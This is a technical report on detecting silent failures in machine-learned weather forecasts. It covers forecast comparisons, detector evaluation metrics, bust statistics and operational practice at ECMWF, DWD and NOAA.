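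The model climate has to match the model that made the forecast. Zsótér computed the index for one temperature forecast at Reading, England, using two versions of the model climate that differed by almost 1 °C, and got 0.20 with one and 0.32 with the other. ECMWF publishes the index for the IFS but apparently not for AIFS, according to slides from yoho.jp (2026). An index for AIFS would need a set of past AIFS forecasts, which ECMWF has listed as under development.

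*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) describes a model climate for another machine-learned model, SFNO, made with nearly the same settings as ECMWF's, so computing power is not the main obstacle. For AIFS, the harder question is which years to use. AIFS ENS v2 was trained on weather up to 2024, so its forecasts for the training years may be better than its current forecasts, and their distribution may differ too.

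### Disagreement with another forecast

When a centre subtracts one forecast from another for the same time, the unknown true value cancels and only the difference between their errors remains. If AIFS predicts 12 °C and the IFS predicts 4 °C, at least one of them must be off by 4 °C or more. Strong disagreement therefore means that at least one forecast has a large error, but it doesn't show which one.

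Agreement proves much less, because an error that both forecasts share also cancels. If each has an RMSE of 2 K and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the typical difference between them is

$$D = 2\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\ \text{K}.$$

If the errors of two forecasts each have a standard deviation of 2 K, the difference between the forecasts has a standard deviation of 2 K when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.9 K when the correlation is 0.9, although the forecasts are equally wrong in both cases. The reference level for an alarm should therefore come from past differences between the same two systems at the same lead time.

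Suppose 5% of forecasts fail badly and a second system disagrees with 5% of the good ones. If the second system rarely fails at the same time as the first, it might disagree with 95% of the failed forecasts. Agreement then lowers the chance of failure from 5% to 0.3%. If the second system shares half of the failures, agreement lowers the chance only to 2.7%.

According to ECMWF, AIFS ENS v2 starts from the analysis of the IFS control forecast and was fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2018 to 2024. If the starting analysis makes a storm too weak, AIFS and the IFS both start with the same error. In the Alpine storm of April 2025, both ensembles predicted too little rain, and ECMWF found that their forecasts also evolved similarly. Their agreement on the general course of the event was useful, but it hid their shared error in the amount of rain.

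Comparing AIFS with the IFS is still a good test for faults in the machine-learned model itself, such as failing to intensify a storm because the training data contained no strong ones. Comparing it with a second machine-learned model is a weaker test, because that model was probably trained on ERA5 too. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to fail on the same records. But a second model can reveal errors specific to one design or training run. ECMWF stopped running the outside models in May 2026, so a centre that wants this comparison has to run a second model itself or get forecasts from elsewhere, such as NOAA's AIGFS.

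The physics-based forecast isn't always more trustworthy. During a persistent winter high, a disagreement about temperature may reflect the known bias of the IFS. In its training slides on the heavy rain in south-eastern Norway on 4 October 2025, ECMWF concludes only that AIFS's performance on rain varies from event to event.

### Disagreement with the previous run

A centre can also compare today's five-day forecast with yesterday's six-day forecast, since both are for the same day. This requires no second model, and a sudden change between the two may indicate a new fault in the input or weather that depends on small details.

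Some change is normal because today's run has newer observations. If both forecasts were perfect conditional means, the mean squared change between them would equal the reduction in mean squared error. With an RMSE of 3 K on day six and 2.5 K on day five, the typical change would be

$$\sqrt{3^2 - 2.5^2} \approx 1.7\ \text{K}.$$

A change of 6 K from yesterday's forecast would stand out, but it could just as well correct an old mistake as introduce a new one. If the forecasts are perfect conditional means, the change doesn't even indicate whether today's forecast is too warm or too cold.

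Forecasts that change little from run to run are also weak evidence of accuracy, because successive runs share the model, its training data and much of the information in the analysis. A network that forecasts every strong hurricane as too weak will do so in each run. Magnusson shows how successive IFS and AIFS ensemble forecasts developed for the January false alarm. No published study appears to have measured how well changes between runs predict the errors of a machine-learned model.

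### What gets past each check

The entries below are deductions from how each check works, not measured detection rates. The third column assumes that the physics-based forecast starts from the same analysis.

| Failure | Physical checks | Physics-based forecast | Previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale noise | Detect it | Differs, but only at small scales | Misses it if every run is noisy |
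| Blurred storm with weak winds | Spectrum shows blur, but good forecasts blur too | Often differs | May differ, as blur lessens at shorter lead times |
| Realistic low in the wrong place | Miss it | Differs unless it makes the same error | Differs if new observations move the low |
| Storm stronger than any in the training data | Miss it if the weak storm is balanced | Differs if it intensifies the storm | Misses it if every run weakens the storm |
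| Plausible but wrong analysis | Miss it | Misses it | May differ when the fault begins |
| Wrong units or date in the network's input | Detect some cases | Usually differs | Differs when the fault begins |

The EFI has no column because it doesn't test for any of these failures. It may be high in the fourth case, since even a weakened hurricane is unusual weather in most places, but it wouldn't show that the real storm will be stronger.

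To detect an error in its own analysis, a centre needs a forecast that starts from another centre's analysis. The two analyses are still not fully independent, because weather services use many of the same satellite and balloon observations. Both may miss a storm that is developing where nobody has good measurements.

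## Testing whether a detector works

To replace deductions like those in the table above with measured rates, a forecast centre has to run each check on past cases and count its hits and misses. It first has to decide what a detector should detect.

### Unfamiliar inputs or large errors

A typical test of an out-of-distribution score mixes familiar cases with cases from another source and measures how well the score separates them. The labels record each case's source, so they are the same for every model. A test of failure detection instead labels each case by whether a particular model got it wrong.

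Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for the second kind of label. They define the scope of a network $f$ as the inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside the scope. Another network has a different scope and so needs a different monitor. The OOD label is also partly a matter of taste. When the researchers brightened photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, and there was no obvious step at which the images became OOD.

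They then calculated what share of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no category for, the median share was below 93%, because the network also made errors on familiar images. When the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

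The choice of label also changed the ranking of six real monitors. Outside-the-Box clearly detected the most errors, but at least one other monitor detected more unfamiliar images. Its detection rate rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision, when the researchers fitted it without the training images that the network had misclassified. A forecast centre could similarly fit a distance score only to starting states that led to good forecasts.

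*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from four research fields that all aim to prevent silent failures but rarely test their methods against each other's. Across a realistic range of changes to the images, no method beat the simplest one, which uses the probability the network gives to its own answer. Mahalanobis distance did well on images of entirely new things but badly on subtler changes. On familiar wildlife photographs, an average of 18.8% of the answers it accepted were wrong across all thresholds, compared with 8.6% for the simple method. A new OOD score for weather forecasts should therefore at least beat ensemble spread, the nearest equivalent to the simple method.

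Later papers that use the failure label include *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies it to camera-based aircraft landing. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most metrics still treat detecting misclassifications and detecting outliers as separate tasks, although a system in use receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

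Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the opposite criticism of the same scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that high uncertainty is a poor sign of unfamiliarity because a network can also be uncertain about a familiar input. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem. It matters less to a forecaster, since a warning about familiar but unpredictable weather is useful.

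Guérin and colleagues' definition needs one change for weather because the same analysis can lead to several outcomes, so even the best possible monitor can only estimate the chance of a large error. Suppose 10% of days have a 20% chance of failure and the rest have a 1% chance. A monitor that raises an alarm on exactly the risky days still catches only 69% of failures, and 80% of its alarms are false.

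### Measures of a detector

Each forecast in a test belongs to one of four groups: caught failures (*TP*), missed failures (*FN*), false alarms (*FP*) and good forecasts without an alarm (*TN*). The three basic rates are

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

The false positive rate is the share of good forecasts that set off an alarm. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm ratio, which is 1 minus the precision.

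The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every alarm threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good forecast, with ties counted as half.

The risk-coverage curve shows what happens if a centre withholds the forecasts with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of forecasts it keeps, and risk is their average error. If $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the errors, sorted from the least to the most suspicious forecast, the area under the curve is

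$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i\right).$$

Lower values of this measure are better. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) prefers it to the AUROC because it takes into account the size of each error, whereas the AUROC needs a yes-or-no label.

The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. Take ten temperature forecasts, eight with an error of 1 K, one with 4 K and one with 10 K. The user tolerates 3 K, so two forecasts have failed. Two detectors rank the same ten forecasts from most to least suspicious:

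| | Rank of the 4 K error | Rank of the 10 K error | AUROC | Average error after withholding two | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1st | 4th | 0.88 | 2.1 K | 1.46 K |
| Detector B | 5th | 1st | 0.81 | 1.4 K | 1.28 K |

A is better by AUROC, which counts both failures equally. B is better by AURC because it ranks the 10 K error first. B is the better choice for a user who loses much more from a 10 K error than from a 4 K one.

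AURC also depends on how accurate the forecasts are. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that an ensemble can have a lower risk-coverage curve than a single model simply because it makes fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues regard this dependence on accuracy as an advantage if the aim is fewer silent failures. In their tests on two sets of photographs, ConfidNet had the better AUROC, but averaging 50 runs of a network with random parts switched off had the better AURC because it also made the network more accurate.

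*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) finds that AURC gives too much weight to failures that the detector rates as very safe. It proposes counting the accepted failures as a share of all cases, including the withheld ones. For yes-or-no errors, the area under the resulting curve is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

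where $a$ is the model's accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.014. One with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.80 scores 0.011, which is better. A centre that wants to compare detectors alone should therefore test them on the same forecasts.

Lead time is another baseline, because errors grow during a forecast and any score that rises with every step will seem to predict them. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) controls for this in simulations of magnetised fluids. Withholding the 20% of predictions with the highest expected error cut the average error by 15%, while withholding the latest steps cut it by 5%. The paper also reports an AUROC of 1.0 for unfamiliar flows at some steps, but that figure comes from comparing one unfamiliar simulation with 50 familiar ones.

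### Six busts in 638 forecasts

Forecast busts show how rare failures affect a detector. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, tested a version of the IFS that a machine-learned model steers at scales above about 2,000 km. They define a bust by the anomaly correlation of the height of the 500 hPa surface,

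$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i a_i f_i o_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i f_i^2\;\sum_i a_i o_i^2}},$$

where $f_i$ and $o_i$ are the forecast and analysed departures from normal at each grid point and $a_i$ is the area weight. A perfect forecast scores 100%. A forecast is a bust if it scores below 40% over a region on day six.

The study covers 1 June 2024 to 28 February 2026. One forecast a day makes 638, although the study's captions give 644. The IFS had six busts over Europe. A detector that catches 90% of busts would catch 5.4 of them on average. With a false positive rate of 5%, it would also raise 31.6 false alarms on the other 632 days. Its precision is then

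$$\frac{5.4}{5.4+31.6} \approx 15\%.$$

For half its alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.9%. These are the counts for all three regions, with the precision that the same detector would have:

| Region | IFS busts | Hybrid busts | Precision for the IFS | Precision for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 3 | 15% | 8% |
| North America | 14 | 9 | 29% | 20% |
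| East Asia | 12 | 5 | 26% | 12% |

A better forecast system therefore makes the detector's alarms less reliable, even if the detector hasn't changed. Polichtchouk and colleagues report slightly fewer busts for AIFS Single than for the hybrid, so the detector's alarms would probably have similarly low precision for AIFS Single.

The AUROC does not show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are. An alarm with these two rates has an AUROC of about 0.93 in every row. Accuracy, the measure used to judge the joint likelihood, is even less informative here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 99% of the European forecasts.

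An alarm with a precision of 15% is still informative because it raises the chance of a bust from about 1% to 15%. When there is no alarm, the chance falls to 0.1%.

Polichtchouk and colleagues also found that busts of the hybrid and AIFS Single do not necessarily fall on the same dates. They attribute this to differences between the operational AIFS and the version that steers the hybrid. Both forecasts start from the same analysis, so an input-only alarm with a single threshold gives the same result for both. If only one of them has a bust, the alarm must be wrong for one of them. A centre can't test a monitor for AIFS on a list of IFS busts.

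A bust is also not always a silent failure, because the ensemble may have been wide enough that day to warn users. A forecast like the one for Storm Ciarán, with a good track but winds that were too weak, would probably not count as a bust, since the measure responds to the large-scale pattern.

### Why weather is hard to test on

Six failures are too few to measure a detection rate. If a detector caught five of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 36% to over 99%. If it caught all six, the true rate could still be as low as 54%. Pooling the three regions gives 32 IFS busts, which would narrow the interval but assumes that the detector works equally well in all three.

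Even these intervals are too narrow if some of the busts are related. Forecasts started on successive days can fail because of the same weather system, so six busts may represent only three separate episodes. Bröcker and colleagues note that most evaluations cover only one or a few years, and recommend methods such as bootstrapping. A bootstrap draws many artificial records from the real one and recalculates the detection rate for each. For weather, it should draw whole weeks or months, because drawing single days would make the result look more certain than it is.

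Dependence between days also affects how a centre divides its data. If it assigns days at random to fitting and testing, a test day may follow a nearly identical fitting day. Setting aside whole years for testing avoids most of this problem. Earlier years can't easily supply more failures, because they are usually part of the forecast model's training data.

Choosing the score or threshold that works best on past data introduces a different error, because a useless score can do well by chance. If a researcher tries 20 useless scores that each flag a random 5% of days, there is about an even chance that at least one catches two or more of the six busts. That score would appear to catch at least a third of all busts with few false alarms, then fail on the next year's forecasts. For monitors that needed a threshold, Guérin and colleagues chose the one that best balanced precision and detection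 rate, so their results are close to a best case. A fair test fixes the score and threshold first, then applies them to years that were not used to choose them.

A different reference analysis can reverse the ranking of two models, so it can also change which forecasts are labeled as failures. The definition of an extreme event matters too. Biegert and colleagues contrast the finding that physics-based models do better on record-breaking weather with Olivetti and Messori's earlier finding that machine-learned models did slightly better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. A detector tested on one definition may not work for the other.

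### A shared set of extreme events

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of cases from 2020 to 2024, covering heatwaves, major freezes, days with severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air. Where possible, it checks forecasts against observations instead of ERA5. It uses hourly station temperatures for heat and cold, reports of hail and tornadoes from North America and Australia for severe thunderstorms, and recorded tracks for tropical cyclones. It still uses ERA5 for atmospheric rivers.

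A benchmark made only of disasters would reward a model that forecasts disasters too often. McGovern and colleagues therefore add marginal events for heat, cold and severe thunderstorms. These events would also help test detectors, because a monitor that sounds whenever the weather is unusual would raise false alarms on many of them.

The benchmark evaluates forecasts, so researchers would have to add labels to test a detector. They would run a model on every case, choose an error tolerance for each hazard and mark the forecasts whose errors exceeded it. Many of the extreme events would count as successes because the model forecast them well.

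Precision measured on such a collection would not apply to daily forecasting. If half the cases were failures, the detector from the bust example would have a precision of 95%, instead of 15% in Europe. The benchmark could help compare detection rates across hazards, but a centre would still need an unbroken run of ordinary days to count false alarms.

Bröcker and colleagues also warn that developers may start to fit their models to a standard test. They add that good behaviour in a few cases is weaker evidence for a machine-learned model than for a physics-based one, because the machine-learned model has no built-in equations that would make it behave the same way elsewhere.

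### Leaving events out on purpose

McGovern and colleagues chose 2020 to 2024 because many models did not train on those years, but newer models such as AIFS ENS v2 have. They argue that keeping all five years out of training would be worth the effort.

This can make operational models less accurate. Polichtchouk and colleagues compared two versions of the model that steers their hybrid, one fine-tuned on analyses up to 2020 and one up to 2023. The more recent data improved the hybrid's scores by up to 10%. A centre would therefore probably train a separate version for testing, and the results would apply to the operational version only if the two behave alike.

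A smaller step is to withhold selected events. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) does this for StormGen, a model that generates artificial storms. The researchers removed from training the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. They then had the model generate 32 versions of each withheld storm from its initial rainfall. They point out that a random split would not test whether the model can generate storms more extreme than those it was trained on, because equally extreme storms would end up in both the training and test sets.

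Wessel and colleagues suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the model to find out how much a forecast depends on similar past events. The same method could test a detector. As in the FourCastNet hurricane experiment, researchers would train one version of a model on data that includes strong storms and another on data without them, then forecast the same strong storms with both. A good detector should raise many more alarms for the version trained without strong storms. If it raises alarms equally often for both, it is responding to the storms rather than to the gap in the model's training.

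Researchers would also have to keep the withheld storms out of any fine-tuning data and the detector's training data. They would have to remove more than one famous storm, because a model can learn from similar storms in other ocean basins, as FourCastNet did. The test also covers only the kinds of storm they chose to withhold.

### When can a detector be learned at all?

No test can cover every kind of unfamiliar input, so theorists have studied whether a detector that learns only from familiar data can be guaranteed to perform well. They call OOD detection learnable for a class of paired familiar and unfamiliar distributions if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible detector for every pair in the class.

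Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this is impossible in general when the two distributions can overlap. Overlap also limits how well any detector can perform. In the earlier example, a software fault makes a region 1 K too cold, but temperatures there normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 K, so many faulty values look like ordinary cold days. If the values are normally distributed, no detector that uses only one day's temperature can have an AUROC above 76%, even if its designer knows both distributions exactly.

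Separating the distributions does not always help, because many different boundaries may fit the familiar examples. Fang and colleagues find that learning is possible under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In uniform learning, a fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution in the class. Non-uniform learning guarantees only that the algorithm will eventually succeed, after a number of examples that can't be known in advance. They show that even this weaker guarantee can fail if the only assumption is that the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap.

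The weaker guarantee holds if a gap of known width $\tau$ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The method accepts an input only if it cannot be unfamiliar under any distribution consistent with the training examples. With a known gap, it accepts every input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, the guarantee becomes uniform. Similar results hold without a gap if either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density.

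A temperature field in the wrong units probably leaves such a gap, but a storm slightly stronger than any on record does not. The non-uniform guarantee also has little practical use when the record has a fixed length, because a forecast centre can't work out from it whether 44 years are enough.

These results concern unfamiliar inputs rather than forecast errors. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) comes closer to what a forecaster needs. Its algorithm takes training examples with known answers and a batch of new inputs without them. It either rejects the batch or returns a predictor with a guaranteed limit on its error, and it may reject only if the distribution has changed. The guarantee requires some relation between the old and new data, since otherwise the training examples could not be used to predict the new answers.

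*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions and gives efficient algorithms for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than AIFS. The approach also accepts or rejects a whole batch at once, so even a weather version could at most approve a month of analyses together, without a separate guarantee for each forecast.

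## Using monitors in a forecast centre

A forecast centre has minutes or hours to respond to an alarm, usually long before anyone can verify the forecast. The right response depends on the cause. If a file has the wrong units, an operator can correct it and rerun the model, but a storm that looks too weak needs a forecaster's judgement.

### One forecast cycle

The table shows one way to organise the checks at a centre that starts a new forecast every six hours. The times are illustrative.

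| Stage | Time available | Who sees the alarm | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | A few minutes before the run | Operator on shift | Correct the input, or start from an older analysis |
| Score of the starting state | Seconds, while the model runs | Operator, then forecaster | Look for a fault, or widen the stated uncertainty |
| Checks on the finished fields | A few minutes after the run | Operator, and developers if the fault recurs | Rerun, or withhold a variable |
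| Comparison with other forecasts | Minutes for the previous run, longer for a new physics-based run | Forecaster | Use the physics-based forecast, or present both outcomes |
| Release | None for automatic users, up to hours for a warning | Forecaster and users | Flag the data, or adjust the warning by hand |
| Verification | Six hours to 15 days after the start | Developers | Reset thresholds, publish the fault, or retrain |

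Rerunning a machine-learned model is quick. NOAA's AIGFS, for example, takes about 40 minutes to produce a 16-day forecast, according to TechSpot. Finding the fault usually takes longer. If the operator can't repair the analysis in time, the model can start from the previous one. The forecast loses little accuracy if that older analysis is sound. If the RMSE grows from 2.5 K on day five to 3 K on day six, starting six hours earlier adds only about 0.1 K to the five-day error.

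The forecast run can begin before the starting state has been scored. A high score may mean faulty input or rare but real weather, so the operator can compare the flagged region with the observations there or with another centre's analysis. If they agree, the forecaster should treat the forecast with caution and use past errors to decide how much to widen the error margin. If forecasts with similarly high scores had an RMSE of 3 K instead of the usual 2 K, the margin should be 1.5 times as wide. If their errors were no larger than usual, there is no reason to widen it. Widening it automatically could also do harm, because ECMWF lists too much spread as a known issue of AIFS ENS.

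Once the fields are finished, a rerun helps only if something went wrong during the calculation, since a deterministic model gives practically the same forecast from the same input. If the rainfall in an AIFS run is faulty, the centre can withhold it and release the other fields, because rainfall doesn't feed back into the model.

Typhoon Sinlaku, a category 5 storm in the western Pacific in April 2026, illustrates why a forecaster needs to assess disagreements between forecasts. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, compare the storm's track in the German weather service's machine-learned model, AICON, and its physics-based model, ICON. AICON had the better track in the forecasts from 9 and 10 April, when the storm was still fairly weak, so a rule that always preferred ICON would have picked the worse track on those days. AICON lost this advantage as the storm intensified, and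 part of its track in the 12 April forecast lay outside the whole ICON ensemble.

Both models also underestimated Sinlaku's intensity, so a forecaster who relied on either would have done the same. Japanese and American agencies put the storm's lowest pressure at 905 and 890 hPa, respectively. ICON's storm was not that deep, and AICON's was weaker still.

Many users receive the forecast without a forecaster's comments. For example, the German weather service (DWD) releases AICON's output as open data, so an energy company can feed it directly into its own software. To warn such users, a centre has to put a flag in the data files, and the users have to program their software to read it.

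The centre should keep the raw forecast and a record of every alarm and response for verification. Suppose a forecaster raises the predicted strength of a storm after an alarm, and the storm arrives as strong as the corrected forecast. The alarm looks false if the centre judges it by the corrected forecast, although it prevented a bad forecast.

### Combining two alarms

A centre with two alarms can respond when either one sounds or only when both do. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that alarms A and B sound, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. Then

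$$P(\text{both}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}, \qquad P(\text{either}) = a + b - P(\text{both}).$$

These formulas apply separately to failed and good forecasts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 forecasts fail. Alarm A detects 80% of the failures and alarm B detects 60%, and each sounds for 5% of the good forecasts.

| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
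| B alone | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| Either, independent | 92 | 965 | 9% |
| Both, independent | 48 | 25 | 66% |
| Either, correlation 0.5 | 82 | 730 | 10% |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 58 | 260 | 18% |

If the alarms are independent, responding only when both sound makes most responses worthwhile but misses more than half the failures. With a correlation of 0.5, most of that gain in precision disappears because the false alarms often coincide. Responding when either alarm sounds then catches only two more failures than A alone but means responding to 235 more false alarms.

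The chance of failure also depends on which alarm sounds. In the correlated case, it is 18% if both alarms sound, 9% if only A sounds and 0.9% if only B sounds. Because 0.9% is no higher than the overall failure rate, an alarm from B alone gives no reason to act.

Two scores of the same starting state are likely to be strongly correlated, since both respond to unusual weather whether or not the model handles it well. An input score and a check of the finished fields are probably less correlated, though a violent storm could set off both. A centre can measure the overlap in false alarms fairly soon. Over the 632 days without a bust in the European example, both alarms would go off on about two days if they were independent, and on about 17 days if their correlation were 0.5. Measuring the overlap in detected failures takes much longer, because there were only six busts.

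### How AICON became operational

AICON began running around the clock on 2 September 2025 and became fully operational on 2 March 2026. In between, it ran in near real time under constant supervision by DWD's operators. Göcke and colleagues describe redundant hardware, spare computing capacity to absorb delays, continuous monitoring of production, and troubleshooting procedures for the operators. The developers rewrote the code that runs the model, leaving out unused features, and a second person checked most changes.

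They also packaged the model and all its software in a container, so that test and operational computers run the same software. Physics-based models are normally required to produce exactly the same output when rerun from the same input. They did not require this of AICON because the extra computing outweighed the benefit, so an operator who reruns it after an alarm has to allow for small differences.

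Most of these measures protect against crashes, delays and mismatched software. To find forecasts that were plausible but wrong, DWD relied on verification against observations and on its forecasters, who compared AICON with ICON and other models almost daily. They looked mainly at rain, temperature, wind and pressure over Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead.

The forecasters found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. They also noticed that it tended to underpredict strong winds and extremes and sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains on rainfall. DWD gives no figures for this evaluation, which was meant partly to help forecasters get to know and trust the model.

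A comparison with satellite-based rainfall estimates revealed another fault. About 72 hours into a forecast, AICON starts to produce unrealistically heavy rain at certain coastal grid points, and the number of affected points grows with lead time. The forecasters were unlikely to find this fault because they focused on the first three days. It resembles the rain spots that ECMWF removed from AIFS. DWD was still investigating the fault in August 2026.

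Since March 2026, DWD has based its weather warnings partly on AICON's forecasts. ICON still runs alongside AICON and supplies its starting state.

### What other centres publish

ECMWF maintains public lists of known issues for both versions of AIFS and updated them on 13 May 2026, the day after it introduced Cycle 50r1. Users can report new problems through its support portal. ECMWF also directs users to scorecards that compare the current AIFS and IFS.

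Some entries on the lists describe how a model fault affects forecast products. For example, AIFS Single smooths temperature gradients, and software that draws weather fronts looks for gradients above a threshold. According to ECMWF, the total length of the fronts the software finds will therefore shrink as lead time increases. ECMWF training slides show other faults, including blocky cloud patterns and spurious snowfall. In a webinar series described in Magnusson (2025), *Machine Learning in NWP*, ECMWF taught operational forecasters about known issues and asked how they used the models.

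A list like this makes some failures less silent because users know what to expect, but they can't use it to tell which of next week's forecasts will be unusually bad.

Besides its verification pages, NOAA publishes descriptions of changes to its machine-learned systems. For the first version of AIGFS, NOAA changed the training loss to reduce the double penalty and improve hurricane intensity. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced version 1.1 at 3:20 pm Eastern time on 27 July, but the upgrade had begun with that day's 12:00 UTC (8 am Eastern) run. A company that monitors AIGFS for drift could have seen the change before it read the notice.

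None of these centres reports using an OOD score routinely for its machine-learned forecasts. The closest published equivalent is ECMWF's observation checker, which doesn't score the starting state of AIFS. Centres may run internal checks they haven't described publicly.

### Guidance on drift and retraining

In their 2026 white paper for ECMWF, Schmidt and colleagues say that retraining is the usual remedy for drift and that a centre can automate it in stages. At first, people prepare the data, train the model and install it. Later, a drift alarm can start the training automatically, and eventually software can also test and install the new model.

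The Cycle 50r1 experiment suggests caution about retraining models automatically. A trigger based on input drift alone would have retrained all five models, although only three got worse. ECMWF's first attempt to adapt AIFS, using only the new data, also worked poorly. It would be safer to retrain only when there is evidence of larger forecast errors, and to have a person compare the new model with the old one before the new one goes into service.

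The companion *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) turn the advice into a checklist. Developers "should" monitor the distribution of the input, define triggers for any automatic retraining, and have a procedure for keeping forecasts available when input data are missing. They "must" document their monitoring and review the training data if performance declines. The checklist names suitable statistical tests but sets no alarm thresholds. It is voluntary because, according to the white paper, weather models are not high-risk systems under the European Union's AI Act.

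The white paper, first submitted in May 2025 and last corrected in February 2026, notes that guidelines from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, were lacking on most of these topics. In October 2025, WMO's congress agreed to develop a new strategy that includes AI for its network of forecasting centres, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*.

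Work since then has concentrated on comparing models. WMO's *Artificial intelligence* page, from mid-2026, reports that expert groups are still developing ways to compare machine-learned, physics-based and hybrid systems. According to WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction*, the results of one such comparison are meant to support future verification standards. Such standards would help a centre choose a model, but not decide how to respond to an alarm. As of early December 2026, WMO does not appear to have published guidance on monitoring machine-learned forecasts in daily operation.

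### Whether to keep a physics-based fallback

ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that operational machine-learned systems still rely on conventional data assimilation for their starting state. There is disagreement over whether centres also need to keep running physics-based forecasts that extend 10 or 15 days ahead.

One argument for keeping physics-based models is that they can intensify a storm beyond anything in the machine-learned models' training data. WMO adds that they supply training data and help experts judge whether machine-learned output is plausible. They can also improve the forecast on ordinary days. In NOAA's initial tests, the hybrid ensemble HGEFS consistently did better than either the machine-learned or the physics-based ensemble alone, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

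The main argument against requiring every weather service to have a large physics-based system is cost. TechSpot reports that an AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics-based equivalent. Many services could never afford a large physics-based system, so the requirement would stop them from running their own forecasts at all. In a WMO pilot project in Malawi, forecasters run the machine-learned model Bris locally and compare it with the forecasts they already receive.

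Physics-based systems can also have faults that users don't know about. ECMWF made an emergency correction to soil moisture in the IFS on 14 May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner. The dependence on a physics-based analysis may also weaken. In November 2026, ECMWF described a real-time run of its prototype that forecasts directly from observations.

Even where a fallback exists, switching to it after every alarm can make forecasts worse. Suppose the physics-based forecast is 0.3 K less accurate than the machine-learned one on good days and 3 K more accurate when the machine-learned one fails. If $p$ is the precision of the alarm, switching reduces the average error when

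$$3p > 0.3\,(1-p),$$

which means a precision above 9%. If both forecasts start from the same faulty analysis, the physics-based one may be only 1 K better on the bad days. The alarm then needs a precision above 23%. An alarm with a precision of 15%, as in the example of European busts, would justify switching in the first case but not in the second.

The evidence in late 2026 favours keeping several physics-based systems worldwide rather than one at every weather service. A service without its own can use another centre's forecasts if the data arrive reliably. In November 2026, WMO's infrastructure commission approved technical rules for the system that services use to exchange data (WMO, 2026).

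### Whether frequent alarms help forecasters

Forecasters may become less attentive as they get used to a good model. Andrew Tupper, WMO's chief of early warning services, warns in the Fiji Sun's *‘Don’t switch your brain off’* (2026) that AI can confidently give a wrong answer when its input is poor, and urges forecasters to stay alert. Alarms could direct their attention to the forecasts that need it. Even an alarm that is usually wrong, like the one in the European bust example, can be worth having if responding to it takes only a quick look at another model.

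AICON illustrates how misplaced trust could develop. Göcke and colleagues measured how far new forecasts move away from the eventual outcome after an earlier one was closer. If successive forecasts of Friday's temperature are too cold by 4, 1, 3 and 0 K, the score is 2 K, because the third forecast is 2 K further from the outcome than the second. AICON scored lower than ICON for all the surface variables they tested. They point out that forecasters may trust such steady forecasts more, although steadiness is only weak evidence of accuracy.

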